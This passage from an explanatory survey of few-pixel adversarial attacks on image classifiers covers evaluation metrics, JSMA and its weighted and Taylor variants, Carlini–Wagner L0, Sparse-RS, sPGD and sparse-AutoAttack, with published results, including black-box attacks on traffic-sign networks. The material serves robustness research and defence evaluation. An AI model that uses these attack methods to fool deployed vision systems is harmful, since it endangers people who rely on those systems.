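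Neither figure measures how many clean images the classifier rejects. A classifier that rejects every image reduces the attack's success rate to zero but is useless. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a stricter definition that rules out such a classifier. A classifier is robust on an image only if it accepts and correctly classifies the clean version, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within the attacker's limit.

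Suppose the threshold in the example also rejects 95 of the 950 correctly classified clean images. Then 695 images pass Tramèr's test against this attack if none of those 95 are among the 160 on which the attack succeeds, and 790 pass if all of them are. If the threshold instead rejected 475 of the clean images, between 315 and 475 would pass, but the attack's success rate would still be 16.8%.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector on a CIFAR-10 network attacked with PGD, a dense attack, at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The network alone had a clean accuracy of 92.49% and a robust accuracy of zero. With the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, clean accuracy fell to 88.70% and robust accuracy rose to 99.27%. Because the network classified none of the attacked images correctly, the 99.27% consists of rejections. Under Tramèr's definition, robust accuracy could not exceed the clean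 accuracy of 88.70%.

One way to measure an attack against a detector is to first fix the share of clean images that the detector rejects. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports "SR@5", the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's threshold rejects 5% of clean images. A value of 94% could mean that 94% of the attacked images reached the target class and the detector caught none of them, or that all of them reached it and the detector caught 6%.

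Tramèr also proved that a detector robust up to some distance can be turned into a classifier robust up to half that distance, which helps in judging reports of successful detection. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches all images within the half-distance for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within the half-distance. Any image it finds is within the full distance of the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

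The search is far too slow to use, but the proof works for any distance measure, including L0. A detector that withstands 20 changed pixels can therefore, in principle, be converted into a classifier that withstands 10. When Tramèr applied the conversion to 14 published detectors in 2021, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, which made their reported results doubtful.

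### Scoring all thresholds at once

A detector's results depend on the chosen threshold, so researchers often use a score that covers every possible threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked images that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. *RAID* (2020) describes the area under this curve, ROC-AUC, as the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one.

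If three clean images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two attacked images have 0.3 and 0.7, the attacked image is more uncertain in five of the six pairs of one clean and one attacked image, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the attacked images tend to have lower uncertainties than the clean ones.

Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false-positive rate. Suppose one detector scores 90% of attacked images above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image. A second detector scores 10% of clean images above every attacked image and the other 90% below every attacked image. Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.9. At a threshold that flags 1% of clean images, the first catches 90% of the attacks and the second catches none. *Adversarial Examples Are Not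 Easily Detected* (2017) recommends reporting at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

ROC-AUC also doesn't measure whether the accepted answers are right. Feng and colleagues use average selective accuracy, which does. They mix equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rank them by total uncertainty. They reject the most uncertain 0%, 1%, and so on up to 99%, measure the accuracy on the remaining images each time, and average the results.

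Feng and colleagues calculate their reference values by assuming that the network gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong. A perfect ranking removes the attacked images first, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100% once half the images are gone. They treat this rise as linear, which gives an average accuracy of 87.5%. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 50% throughout. The worst ranking removes the clean images first and averages 12.5%.

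Accuracy rises along a curve. After a perfect ranking has rejected a share r of the images, accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r), which is 67% at r = 0.25, whereas a straight line would give 75%. The best possible average is about 84.7% and the worst is about 15.3%, so a score of 15% means near-total failure. Feng and colleagues report a lowest score of 15.15%, from a related half-and-half test.

The 50% benchmark also changes if the attack fails on some images. Mixing the 1,000 clean images from the worked example with their 1,000 attacked versions gives 950 + 190 correct answers out of 2,000, or 57%. Random rejection would score 57%, and anyone comparing that with 50% would wrongly conclude that the uncertainty estimate was useful.

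Robust accuracy and rejection scores can rank classifiers differently. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifiers under AutoAttack, the suite of dense attacks. The paper's rejection score is the share of images that a classifier accepts but misclassifies, averaged over all thresholds. With basic data augmentation, IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP, two of the existing training methods with the highest robust accuracy, did comparatively poorly on this score. AT-AWP, another existing method, had lower robust accuracy but the best combined score on clean and attacked images.

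### Choices that change a few-pixel result

Papers differ on whether an L0 budget counts pixels or colour values. JSMA's original budget of 14.5% allows 148 changes on a CIFAR-10 image if it counts the 1,024 pixels, but 445 if it counts the 3,072 colour values. If those 445 changes were all in different pixels, they would affect 43% of the image. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) runs JSMA on each colour value separately. *Propose with the Gradient* counts whole pixels and lets each take any colour, so its budget of 20 pixels covers up to 60 colour values. Carlini and Wagner consider it unrealistic to let an attacker change one colour of a pixel but not the others, though they used both conventions when comparing their attack with JSMA.

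Papernot and colleagues counted a JSMA attempt as a failure if it used up its pixel budget before reaching the target class. Carlini and Wagner counted any attempt that reached the target as a success, however many pixels it changed, so success rates from the two papers are not comparable. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack without a limit should always succeed eventually, so the useful measure is the mean or median size of the change. They also recommend plotting success against the budget. A single JSMA run shows whether the attack would have succeeded at any smaller budget, because a larger budget only extends the same sequence of changes.

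An attack that tries to minimise the number of changed pixels can look weak at a fixed budget. In *Propose with the Gradient*, an attack of this kind called σ-zero left a standard CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 26.7% at five pixels. Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of attacks designed for fixed budgets, reduced it to 5.7%.

The number of pixels an attack must change depends on how the target class is chosen. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's logit version of JSMA needed an average of 56 changes for random targets, 20 for the easiest target and 180 for the hardest. Papernot and colleagues allowed only 112, so the same attack would have failed on many of the hardest targets under their limit. Images that the network already misclassifies also lower the easiest-target average, because they need no changes. Carlini and Wagner point out that a network with 80% accuracy would contribute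 zeros for 20% of the images.

**Number of iterations.** Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack's success rate rises. If it does, the original search had not finished, and the measured robust accuracy was too high. This check does not work for the original JSMA at a fixed pixel budget, because the budget fixes the number of rounds. Attacks that can swap pixels in and out can keep searching within the same budget, and *Propose with the Gradient* gives each of its attacks 10,000 steps.

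Papernot and colleagues reported that JSMA changed 4.45% of pixels on average over all attempts and 4.03% over successful ones. The difference is small because few attempts failed. When many fail, an average over successes can be badly misleading. In Carlini and Wagner's tests of an L2 attack on MNIST with one poor choice of objective, the average change was 4.55 for the easiest targets, 3.22 for random targets and 2.93 for the hardest. The average fell because the success rate dropped from 80% to 44% and then 18%, leaving only the easier images in the average.

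Carlini and colleagues recommend counting the classifier as fooled on an image if any attack in the evaluation succeeds on it, because two attacks with equal success rates may succeed on different images. This makes sense only if all the attacks have the same limit on how much they can change the image.

**Choice of test images.** With 1,000 randomly chosen images, a robust accuracy of 19% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Running two attacks on the same images allows a finer comparison, and *Propose with the Gradient* bases its significance tests on the images that only one of the two attacks breaks. The source of the images also affects the results, however large the sample. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran dense attacks on a million images from a captioned-photo collection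 and found a significant gap between ImageNet classifiers' robustness on those images and on the usual ImageNet test set.

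## First experiments on ordinary classifiers, 2015 to 2020

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues ran the first large test of JSMA on a single undefended network whose weights the attacker knew. The network was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images. It had two convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer, then 500 hidden units and ten outputs.

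### The original test on handwritten digits

The first experiment used ten images, one of each digit, and set no limit on the number of pixels changed. JSMA made the classifier label each image as each of the other nine digits, whether it brightened or darkened pixels. The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of MNIST's training, validation and test sets. With nine targets per image, this made 270,000 attempts, each of which could turn up to 112 pixels white.

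The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. The success rates on the three sets were 97.05%, 97.19% and 97.05%, so the network was about as easy to fool on training images as on new ones.

Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that it removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. Another likely reason is that most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves few pixels to darken. Successful attempts changed only 3.62% of pixels on average, but this figure excludes the failed attempts, which were probably harder.

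The 97% figure doesn't hold even for every LeNet. In 2020, Combey and colleagues ran JSMA with the same budget on their own LeNet-type network, which had a test accuracy of 99.49%, and it succeeded in only 87.34% of attempts. They then trained a network with a test accuracy of 98.94%, on which JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on the first 1,000 test images. They attributed the gap to the quality of the networks. Two networks are too few to establish that, but the attack did fail about four times as often on the network that was about half a percentage point more accurate.

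### Easy and hard digits

Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to alter, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach, and 1 and 7 were very hard. Much of this pattern fits an attack that can only add ink, since a 1 needs extra strokes to become an 8, but an 8 would have to lose strokes to become a 1.

Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attack. For the hard pairs of digits, JSMA had to change more pixels before the image left its original class. After that, easy and hard pairs needed about the same number of changes to reach the target. They linked the difference to the network's confidence, which was higher for some starting digits than for others.

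To rank the pairs, they defined the hardness of turning source digit s into target digit t as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. They estimated the integral by running the attack at nine budgets, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. Suppose that raising the budget lifts the success rate from 40% to 90% and the average change from 2% to 4% of pixels. That step adds 0.5 × 3%, or 1.5%, to the hardness.

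Oddly, the formula assigns a hardness of zero to any pair on which the attack never succeeds. This matters little for the network in the experiment, because nearly all attempts succeed well before the largest budget, but the measure could be misleading for a network that resists the attack.

### What people could still read

An altered digit is an adversarial example only if people still read it as the original digit, so Papernot and colleagues asked 349 people on Mechanical Turk whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

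| Images shown | Recognised as a digit | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels turned white | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% turned white | not stated | 71% |

The 14.29% boundary is 112 pixels, the most that JSMA could change in the main experiment. It changed far fewer in most of its successful images. In a separate test of how much each pixel's value changed, people read the altered digits about as well as the originals when the change was at most 0.7 of the full range. However, JSMA has to alter more pixels when it changes each one less, so an attacker cannot minimize both.

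Papernot and colleagues concluded that people cannot perceive the alterations, but their questions only tested whether people could read the digit. A person can read a 4 with white specks around it and still notice the specks. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was also higher for the altered images than for the clean ones in every case, although Papernot and colleagues saw no reason to expect this measure to work as a detector in other settings.

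### Starting with every pixel and removing some

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner showed that JSMA was changing far more pixels than it needed to. Their L0 attack begins with permission to change the whole image and withdraws that permission pixel by pixel:

1. Run their L2 attack on the pixels that may still change, which gives a set of changes δ that reaches the target class.
2. Compute the gradient g of the attack's objective f at the altered image. The product gᵢ × δᵢ estimates how much pixel i's change has helped.
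3. Freeze the pixel that has helped least at its original value.
4. Repeat from the current solution, and stop when the L2 attack can no longer reach the target.

The seemingly simpler method of freezing the pixel with the smallest change left 1.5 times as many altered pixels at the end. A small change to an influential pixel can affect the network's output more than a large change to one with little influence.

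Unlike JSMA, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack can give the remaining pixels any shade, and it readjusts them each time it drops another. Carlini and Wagner compared the two attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with accuracies of 99.5% and 80%, respectively. With no limit on how many pixels could change, nearly every attempt succeeded, so the table gives the average number of pixels changed.

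| Attack | MNIST: easiest target | MNIST: random | MNIST: hardest | CIFAR-10: easiest target | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA, probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

For random targets, even the better version of JSMA needed almost three times as many changes as the L0 attack on MNIST and more than four times as many on CIFAR-10. A network that passes a test using only JSMA, with up to 112 pixels changed, could therefore still have an adversarial example that changes 33 or fewer.

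Defensive distillation was an earlier example of this. The defence trains a second network on the softened probabilities of the first. In its original evaluation, it cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA and the other earlier attacks failed on distilled networks, but that their own L0 attack succeeded on every image. With random targets, it needed 19 changes on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, only slightly more than on ordinary networks.

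Wiyatno and Xu partly disagree with this. In their 2018 tests on distilled networks, probability-based JSMA almost always failed, as expected, with a success rate of 0.1% on MNIST. But the logit version that brightens pixels succeeded on every image, with an average of 37.1 changes on MNIST and 46.8 on CIFAR-10. They counted only the easiest target for each image, which may explain some of the disagreement, but neither paper resolves it.

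### ImageNet

Carlini and Wagner reported a 0% success rate for JSMA on ImageNet photographs because its search over pairs of pixels required too much computation, so this result is not evidence that the Inception v3 network resisted few-pixel changes.

Their L0 attack succeeded on all 1,000 photographs they tried. It changed an average of 48 pixels when any wrong label counted as success, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class. The 410 pixels are about 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for the 16 pixels it needed on the smaller MNIST images.

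A saliency-map attack reached ImageNet much later, with FastJSMA, which Gao described in 2025. It avoids computing the full Jacobian and searching over pairs of pixels. Instead, it computes one gradient that lowers the current class's score and another that also raises the alternatives' scores, then rescales and adds the two to rank the pixels. With N classes, it tries about √N of the most probable alternatives, or roughly 32 for ImageNet, and counts any wrong label as success. On CIFAR-10, it took 2.9% of JSMA's time with comparable success, and it ran on ImageNet photographs for which JSMA ran out of memory.

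Gao overstates the similarity between FastJSMA's ranking and JSMA's by presenting them as mathematically equivalent. JSMA multiplies a pixel's two effects and rejects the pixel if either has the wrong sign, whereas FastJSMA adds its two gradients, so a large value in one can make up for a poor value in the other. Results for one attack may therefore not apply to the other.

### Dropping the target and the direction

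In the original attack, the attacker must choose in advance which wrong class to aim for and whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed the first choice in Non-Targeted JSMA, which lowers the network's output for the true class y until the network predicts any other class. When brightening, it looks for pairs of pixels with α < 0 and β > 0, where α is the pair's effect on class y and β is its combined effect on the other classes. The original attack uses the same conditions for darkening, with the target class in place of y.

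Maximal JSMA removes both decisions. In each round, it scores every pair of pixels for every class c, including the true one:

score = −α_c × β_c

The score is positive when α_c and β_c have opposite signs. The attack selects the combination of pixel pair and class c with the highest score. It then changes the pixels to raise the classifier's output for c if c is a wrong class, or to lower it if c is the true class. It keeps a record of earlier changes so that it doesn't move the same pixel back and forth.

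When the derivatives are taken of probabilities, the score again reduces to α_c², so Maximal JSMA picks the pixel pair and class with the largest combined derivative in magnitude.

Wiyatno and Xu tested these attacks on every correctly classified test image, without an L0 budget. The versions below all use probabilities and move pixels to black or white, and each succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. For the two targeted attacks, the figures are for the wrong class that took the fewest rounds.

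| Attack | Changes on MNIST | Changes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA, brightening | 16.9 | 15.0 |
| JSMA, darkening | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| Non-Targeted JSMA, brightening | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| Non-Targeted JSMA, darkening | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Maximal JSMA | 14.9 | 17.4 |

Maximal JSMA needed the fewest changes on MNIST but did worse than the original on CIFAR-10, despite having more options in every round. This can happen because choosing the most promising change in each round may not minimise the total number of changes. The comparison also favours the targeted attacks, because they are run on all nine targets to find the easiest, while Maximal JSMA runs once.

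Smaller steps altered more pixels but changed the image less overall. When each step moved a pixel by 0.1, up to a total of 0.5, brightening with JSMA changed 41.6 pixels per MNIST image, but the average L2 distance fell from 3.26 to 1.95. The limit of 0.5 also caused some darkening attacks to fail, because a white stroke could only become grey. Targeted darkening succeeded on 80.3% of MNIST images and untargeted darkening on 54.2%.

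Wiyatno and Xu also recorded the entropy of the fooled network's softmax output. With full steps, it averaged between 0.58 and 0.70 on MNIST and between 1.05 and 1.16 on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't specify the unit. If it is nats, the MNIST values are close to 0.693, the entropy of an even split between two classes, which would fit JSMA's early stopping rule.

On the distilled MNIST network, however, the logit versions of the same attacks produced an average entropy of only 0.01 to 0.02. Distillation had made the logits so large that the network classified even images just past the decision boundary with high confidence. A softmax entropy threshold that detects many JSMA images on one network could therefore miss nearly all of them on another, even with the same attack and stopping rule.

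### Weighting the classes and the room left to change

Combey and colleagues kept the fixed target and the brightening, and changed how the saliency map scores pixels. Instead of weighting all the non-target classes equally, Weighted JSMA multiplies the derivative for each of them by its current probability pₖ:

α = ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ

β_W = Σ pₖ × ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ, over all classes k other than t

The score is α × |β_W| if α is positive and β_W is negative, and zero otherwise.

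In the earlier four-class example, the original map accepted a pixel that would lower the target's probability. The weighted sum for that pixel is 0.5 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 + 0 × (−5) = 1.5, which is positive, so Weighted JSMA rejects it.

This works in general because the derivative of the target's log-probability is (1 − p_t) × α − β_W. If α is positive and β_W is negative, both terms raise the target's probability. This is guaranteed only for a small change, but the attack moves each pixel all the way to white.

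Taylor JSMA adds the room a pixel has left. It multiplies each derivative by 1 − xᵢ, the distance from the pixel's current value to white:

α_T = (1 − xᵢ) × α and β_T = (1 − xᵢ) × β_W

Each product is a first-order Taylor estimate of the effect of turning the pixel white. Because the score multiplies α_T by the size of β_T, it includes the square of the pixel's distance from white. For example, Weighted JSMA gives a score of 5 to a pixel at 0.9 with α = 5 and β_W = −1, and a score of 2 to a black pixel with α = 2 and β_W = −1, so it picks the first. Taylor JSMA scores them 0.05 and 2, so it picks the black pixel, which is ten times as far from white. Both new attacks also have versions that add up the values for a pair of pixels, as JSMA does, and these worked better than scoring pixels singly.

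Combey and colleagues tested the pair versions on every test image that their networks classified correctly (9,949 for MNIST and 8,381 for CIFAR-10), with nine targets per image. On both datasets, the attacks could run for up to 56 rounds and change up to 112 values, which is 14.5% of an MNIST image and 3.7% of the colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST changes | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 changes |
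|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

The average number of changes covers only successful attempts, which probably understates the improvement, because the new attacks' averages include many attempts on which JSMA failed, and these are likely to need more changes. JSMA still needed fewer changes on some images. In those cases on MNIST, the new attacks changed fewer than ten extra pixels on average, whereas JSMA changed more than 17 extra when Weighted JSMA needed fewer.

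Weighted JSMA and Taylor JSMA also took less time than JSMA because they needed fewer rounds. For the first 1,000 MNIST test images, JSMA took 3,964 seconds, Weighted JSMA 3,092 and Taylor JSMA 2,797. But when the program processed 1,000 attacks together, each method took about 250 seconds, because a batch finishes only when its slowest attack does.

Training on attacked images made the network somewhat more resistant to attack. Combey and colleagues added 20,000 images made with JSMA to the MNIST training set, and the retrained network kept a test accuracy of about 99.3%. JSMA's success rate fell from 87.34% to 77.94%, and Taylor JSMA's from 98.68% to 85.08%. The network was an ordinary one with no uncertainty estimate, so these results give a rough idea of what retraining alone can achieve against these attacks.

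The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack still needed fewer changes than weighted and Taylor JSMA. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 99.89% of the time and changed 25 values on average, but it took about an hour and a half to attack one image towards all nine target classes, while weighted and Taylor JSMA took 100 seconds. Carlini and Wagner had estimated that their L0 attack was two to ten times slower than their own optimised JSMA, but declined to publish exact times because some of their programs ran in parallel and others did not. The size of JSMA's speed advantage therefore depends on the software.

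### Untargeted attacks on traffic signs

For untargeted attacks, Combey and colleagues used GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They reduced the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, and trained a network that reached a test accuracy of 95.83%. The attacks could again change at most 3.7% of the colour values in an image and were run on the first 1,000 test images.

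| Attack | Success | Average changes | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.7 | 3,604 |
| Non-Targeted Weighted JSMA | 95.31% | 17.6 | 760 |
| Non-Targeted Taylor JSMA | 96.87% | 15.9 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 19.0 | 7,470 |
| Maximal Weighted JSMA | 99.37% | 15.5 | 6,302 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 97.81% | 13.6 | 260,751 |

Weighting the classes helped here too, and Maximal Weighted JSMA came within two changes of the Carlini–Wagner attack in about a fortieth of the time. The Taylor version of Non-Targeted JSMA was five times as fast as the original, but making fewer changes explains only part of this. Even if every failure used the full 112 changes, the averages over all images would be about 29 for the original and 19 for the Taylor version, which accounts for a speed-up of only 1.5 times. The rest presumably comes from differences in the code.

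Combey and colleagues also compared Non-Targeted Taylor JSMA with FGSM, the single-step dense attack. They removed the L0 budget and gave FGSM whichever shift worked best. The saliency-map attack fooled all three networks on every image, while FGSM succeeded on 93.2% of MNIST images, 88.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.5% of the traffic signs. They report smaller L2 distances for their attack, which is true for MNIST (3.49 against 12.80) and the traffic signs (2.88 against 32.54), but on CIFAR-10 FGSM's average was slightly smaller (2.74 against 2.93). FGSM is the weakest of the common dense attacks, so these results don't show how the saliency-map attack compares with PGD.

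All of these success rates are for attackers who have the network's weights. Combey and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign network without using its weights, by crafting images against a substitute trained on its labels. They kept altering each image after the substitute's label changed, because images that barely cross one network's boundary often fail to fool another. With exactly 5% of the colour values changed, the probability version of Non-Targeted Taylor JSMA fooled the substitute every time and the original network 77.2% of the time. With 1% changed, the rates were 80.1% and 50.3%.

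## Current benchmarks of few-pixel attacks and what they show about gradients

The saliency-map attacks of 2015 to 2020 are no longer the strongest few-pixel attacks. The standard test in late 2026 is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs three searches on each image and counts the network as fooled if any of them succeeds. Gradient-guided Random Search, an attack from November 2026, roughly matches it with a single search and less than half the computation. The work on that attack also includes measurements of how well derivatives predict the effect of changing a whole pixel. JSMA relies on such predictions in every round.

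### Random search

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses no derivatives. The attacker sees only the network's class scores and may submit a limited number of images, or queries. The attack picks k pixels at random and gives each a random extreme colour, with red, green and blue each at 0 or 1. It then repeatedly swaps some of these pixels for others and keeps each swap only if the image moves closer to misclassification. Untargeted attacks measure this closeness by the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit and is negative once the network is wrong. The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

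This simple method needs few queries. Sparse-RS fooled a VGG network, a standard ImageNet classifier, on every correctly classified image by changing 150 pixels, with an average of 171 queries and a median of 25. With 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, it succeeded on 97.6% of them.

Croce and colleagues also ran JSMA-CE, a variant of JSMA that needs little enough computation to run on ImageNet. It replaces the Jacobian with the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss and changes one pixel at a time instead of a pair. In each round it picks the pixel whose three colour derivatives have the largest total magnitude, and sets each colour to 0 or 1 according to the derivative's sign. They also tested PGD₀, a form of PGD that reduces its change to k pixels after every step.

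| Attack on ImageNet networks | Error, any wrong class, 50 pixels: VGG | ResNet | Success, random target, 150 pixels: VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-CE | 42.6% | 39.6% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| JSMA-CE, estimated derivatives | 49.6% | 44.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD₀ | 87.0% | 81.2% | 62.8% | 67.8% |
| Sparse-RS | 98.2% | 95.8% | 98.2% | 95.6% |

The errors for 50 pixels include images that the networks misclassified without any attack. Other figures in the paper imply that VGG misclassified about 24% of images this way and ResNet 22%, so JSMA-CE fooled fewer than a quarter of the images that the networks had got right.

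JSMA-CE did better in the untargeted test with estimated derivatives than with exact ones. The exact version builds up one set of 50 pixels, while the version with estimated derivatives keeps updating its estimate and tries the 50 highest-ranked pixels after every ten queries, so it gets about 1,000 attempts within the 10,000-query limit. Those extra attempts probably outweigh the errors in the estimates.

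These results don't carry over directly to the original JSMA, which scores pairs and rejects those that raise the other classes.

A search without derivatives can also test classifiers whose derivatives require too much computation. Croce and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers that run an optimisation for every prediction. An earlier attack limited to 12 pixels had produced error rates of 31% and 23% on 100 images. Sparse-RS raised these rates to 55% and 51%.

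### Gradient steps with a pixel budget

PGD suits dense attacks because the images within an L-infinity limit form a solid block, through which it can move in small steps. It cannot move this way under an L0 limit, because an image halfway between two allowed images may change too many pixels. If the limit is 20 pixels and the two images change 20 each with no overlap, the image halfway between them changes 40.

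Sparse-PGD (sPGD), which Zhong and Liu introduced in *Sparse-PGD* (2024), avoids this difficulty by splitting the change δ into two parts:

δ = p × m

Here p holds a colour change for every pixel, and m is 1 for the k pixels in use and 0 for the rest. The attack also keeps a priority score for every pixel and uses the k pixels with the highest scores. Each step adjusts the colours as PGD would and moves the priorities in the direction that should raise the loss. Small adjustments to the priorities often leave the same k pixels selected. If the selection has not changed for three steps and the network still classifies the image correctly, the attack draws new priorities at random.

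The attack has two versions. The projected version updates the colours of only the k pixels in use, which refines the current selection. The unprojected version updates the colours of all pixels, weighted by their priorities, so a pixel that enters the selection later already has a useful colour. Neither version is stronger on every network.

σ-zero tries to minimise the number of changes instead of working within a fixed budget. The true count is no use to a gradient method because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes and is flat everywhere else, so σ-zero minimises a smooth substitute. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use one such substitute in their own attack, ATOS. A change of size d contributes

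1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²)

to the count. With σ = 0.1, a change of 0.5 counts as almost exactly 1 and a change of 0.05 as 0.12. Lowering σ brings the total closer to the true count. Heshmati and colleagues report success on 100% of images for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but ATOS decides for itself how many pixels to change, so that figure is not comparable with success at a fixed budget.

GreedyPixel ranks the pixels once, by the size of their derivatives in the clean image, then sets them one at a time in that order. JSMA also chooses pixels greedily, but it recomputes its ranking after each change.

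### Why sparse-AutoAttack combines three attacks

Zhong and Liu built sparse-AutoAttack from Sparse-RS and the two versions of sPGD, each with 10,000 iterations. The attacks run in sequence, and each later one is applied only to the images that withstood the earlier ones.

They combined the attacks because each has different weaknesses. With 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, sPGD was stronger than Sparse-RS on networks trained against L2 attacks but weaker on networks trained against L-infinity attacks. The difference was largest on a network that Zhong and Liu had trained against sPGD. The better version of sPGD left that network with a robust accuracy of 75.3%, while Sparse-RS reduced it to 36.2%. Testing the network with sPGD alone would therefore have overstated its robustness by more than a factor of two. Zhong and Liu attribute this to gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial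 examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them.

### Proposing changes and accepting them

All of these attacks repeatedly propose a new set of changed pixels and colours, then decide whether to adopt it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* therefore treats every few-pixel attack as a local search and compares attacks by their rules for proposing and accepting changes. JSMA also fits this description, although the paper doesn't analyse or run it.

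| Attack | How it proposes a change | When it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | adds the pair with the highest saliency score | always |
| sPGD | takes gradient steps on priorities and colours | always |
| Sparse-RS | swaps random pixels, with random extreme colours | only if the loss improves |
| Gradient-guided Random Search | swaps pixels using their derivatives as a loose guide | only if the margin falls |

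A simple model from the paper shows how much the acceptance rule can matter. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 would help the attacker. The attacker may change 20 pixels and succeeds if at least 10 of them are helpful. Suppose also that the derivatives contain no information about which pixels are helpful. An attack that accepts every proposal then tries sets of 20 pixels blindly, and at best about one set in 70 million works.

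An attack that keeps only improvements is far quicker. At the start, about one in 20 outside pixels helps, so the first improving swap takes 20 tries on average. Later swaps take more, with the tenth needing about 45 tries. The whole search takes about 300 tries.

### Why a full pixel change is hard to predict

A derivative gives the slope of the margin at the current image, but a few-pixel attack may move a pixel across its whole range, and the slope can change on the way. Lemma 1 of the paper limits the resulting error. If a pixel has C colour values and v is the change to them, then

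| true change in margin − predicted change | ≤ λ × C / 2

where λ is the greatest rate at which the slope itself changes as that pixel moves, a measure of local curvature.

The proof takes three steps. After the pixel has moved a fraction t of the way, its slope has changed by at most λ × t × ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of the whole move. Multiplying this bound by ‖v‖ and integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives an error of at most λ‖v‖²/2. No colour value can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

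If a black pixel in a grey image has a slope of −1 and a λ of 4, the derivative predicts that turning it white lowers the margin by 1. The error can be as large as 2, so the margin may fall by as much as 3 or rise by as much as 1. If a dense attack brightens the same pixel by only 8/255, the predicted fall is 0.031 and the largest possible error is 0.002. Derivatives are much more reliable for dense attacks because the predicted change shrinks in proportion to the change in the pixel, while the largest possible error shrinks with the square of that change.

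The predicted fall in the margin must exceed λC/2 for the lemma to guarantee that adding a pixel helps. A saliency map also depends on the order of pixels, which the lemma guarantees for two pixels only if their predictions differ by more than the sum of their error limits.

JSMA can make this error in every round. It turns two grey pixels white or black together, so ‖v‖² can be as large as 2, and the same argument allows an error of up to λ, where λ is now the curvature for the pair. The error can affect both the target's logit and the sum of the other logits, and JSMA multiplies its estimates of these two changes. It then changes the pixels without checking that the target has gained, and it never restores them. Recomputing the Jacobian corrects the slopes for the next round but doesn't undo a bad choice.

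The lemma describes a worst case, so it doesn't show that JSMA usually picks poor pixels. In 2015, JSMA succeeded in 97% of attempts on an MNIST network with a budget of 112 pixels, so its choices were good enough for that budget. Wasted changes would help explain why it needed about three times as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, although that attack can also set a pixel to any shade and readjust it.

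### How well derivatives predict real changes

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures the errors directly instead of estimating λ. For each network, the experiment stopped a search just before its 1,000th step on 64 images that had not yet fooled the network. It then tried every possible addition or removal of one pixel and compared the true changes in the margin with the predicted ones. The tests covered 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. Nine of the CIFAR-10 networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist dense attacks.

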